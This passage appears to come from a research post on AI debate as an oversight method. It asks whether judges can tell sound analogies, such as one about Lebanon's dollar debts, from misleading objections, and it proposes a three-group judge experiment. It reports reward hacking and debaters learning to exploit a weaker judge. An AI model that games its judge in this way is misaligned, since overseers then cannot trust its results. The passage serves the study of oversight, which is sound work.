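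Sceptics can reply that an opponent can find a difference in any analogy. A debater could object to the sound argument about Lebanon's dollar debts by saying that governments outlive households and can raise taxes. Both statements are true, and a judge who doesn't understand why households go bankrupt might find them as convincing as the point about dollars.

A judge has to treat those objections differently. The discrimination score from the last section would measure whether it does, if judges heard the best available objection before deciding. If a judge rejected 90% of false analogies, debate would seem to give excellent protection against them, but if the judge also rejected 80% of sound analogies, it would score only 10 points.

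Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, should reduce the number of bad objections that judges hear. An opponent assigned to one side has to attack the argument about Lebanon, while a critic free to agree could accept it. But models don't always stop when they should, as when they kept drawing analogies between legal cases that had nothing in common.

Training debaters to win could make the judge's weaknesses matter more. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the improvement its title describes, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites 2026 work in which debate training reduced reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). It also cites a study in which training with a weaker model as judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to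 exploit the judge. If a judge were regularly persuaded by irrelevant differences, or by comparisons with households, debaters trained to win would learn to use them.

Researchers could run that test on three groups of judges. The first group would hear the household analogy for one of the two invented countries and then the best available objection. A second group would hear only the analogy, so that researchers could measure how much the objection changed the first group's verdicts. A third would hear the objection with an explanation of why it should matter. If only the third group told the two countries apart, debaters would need to explain why a difference matters as well as point it out.
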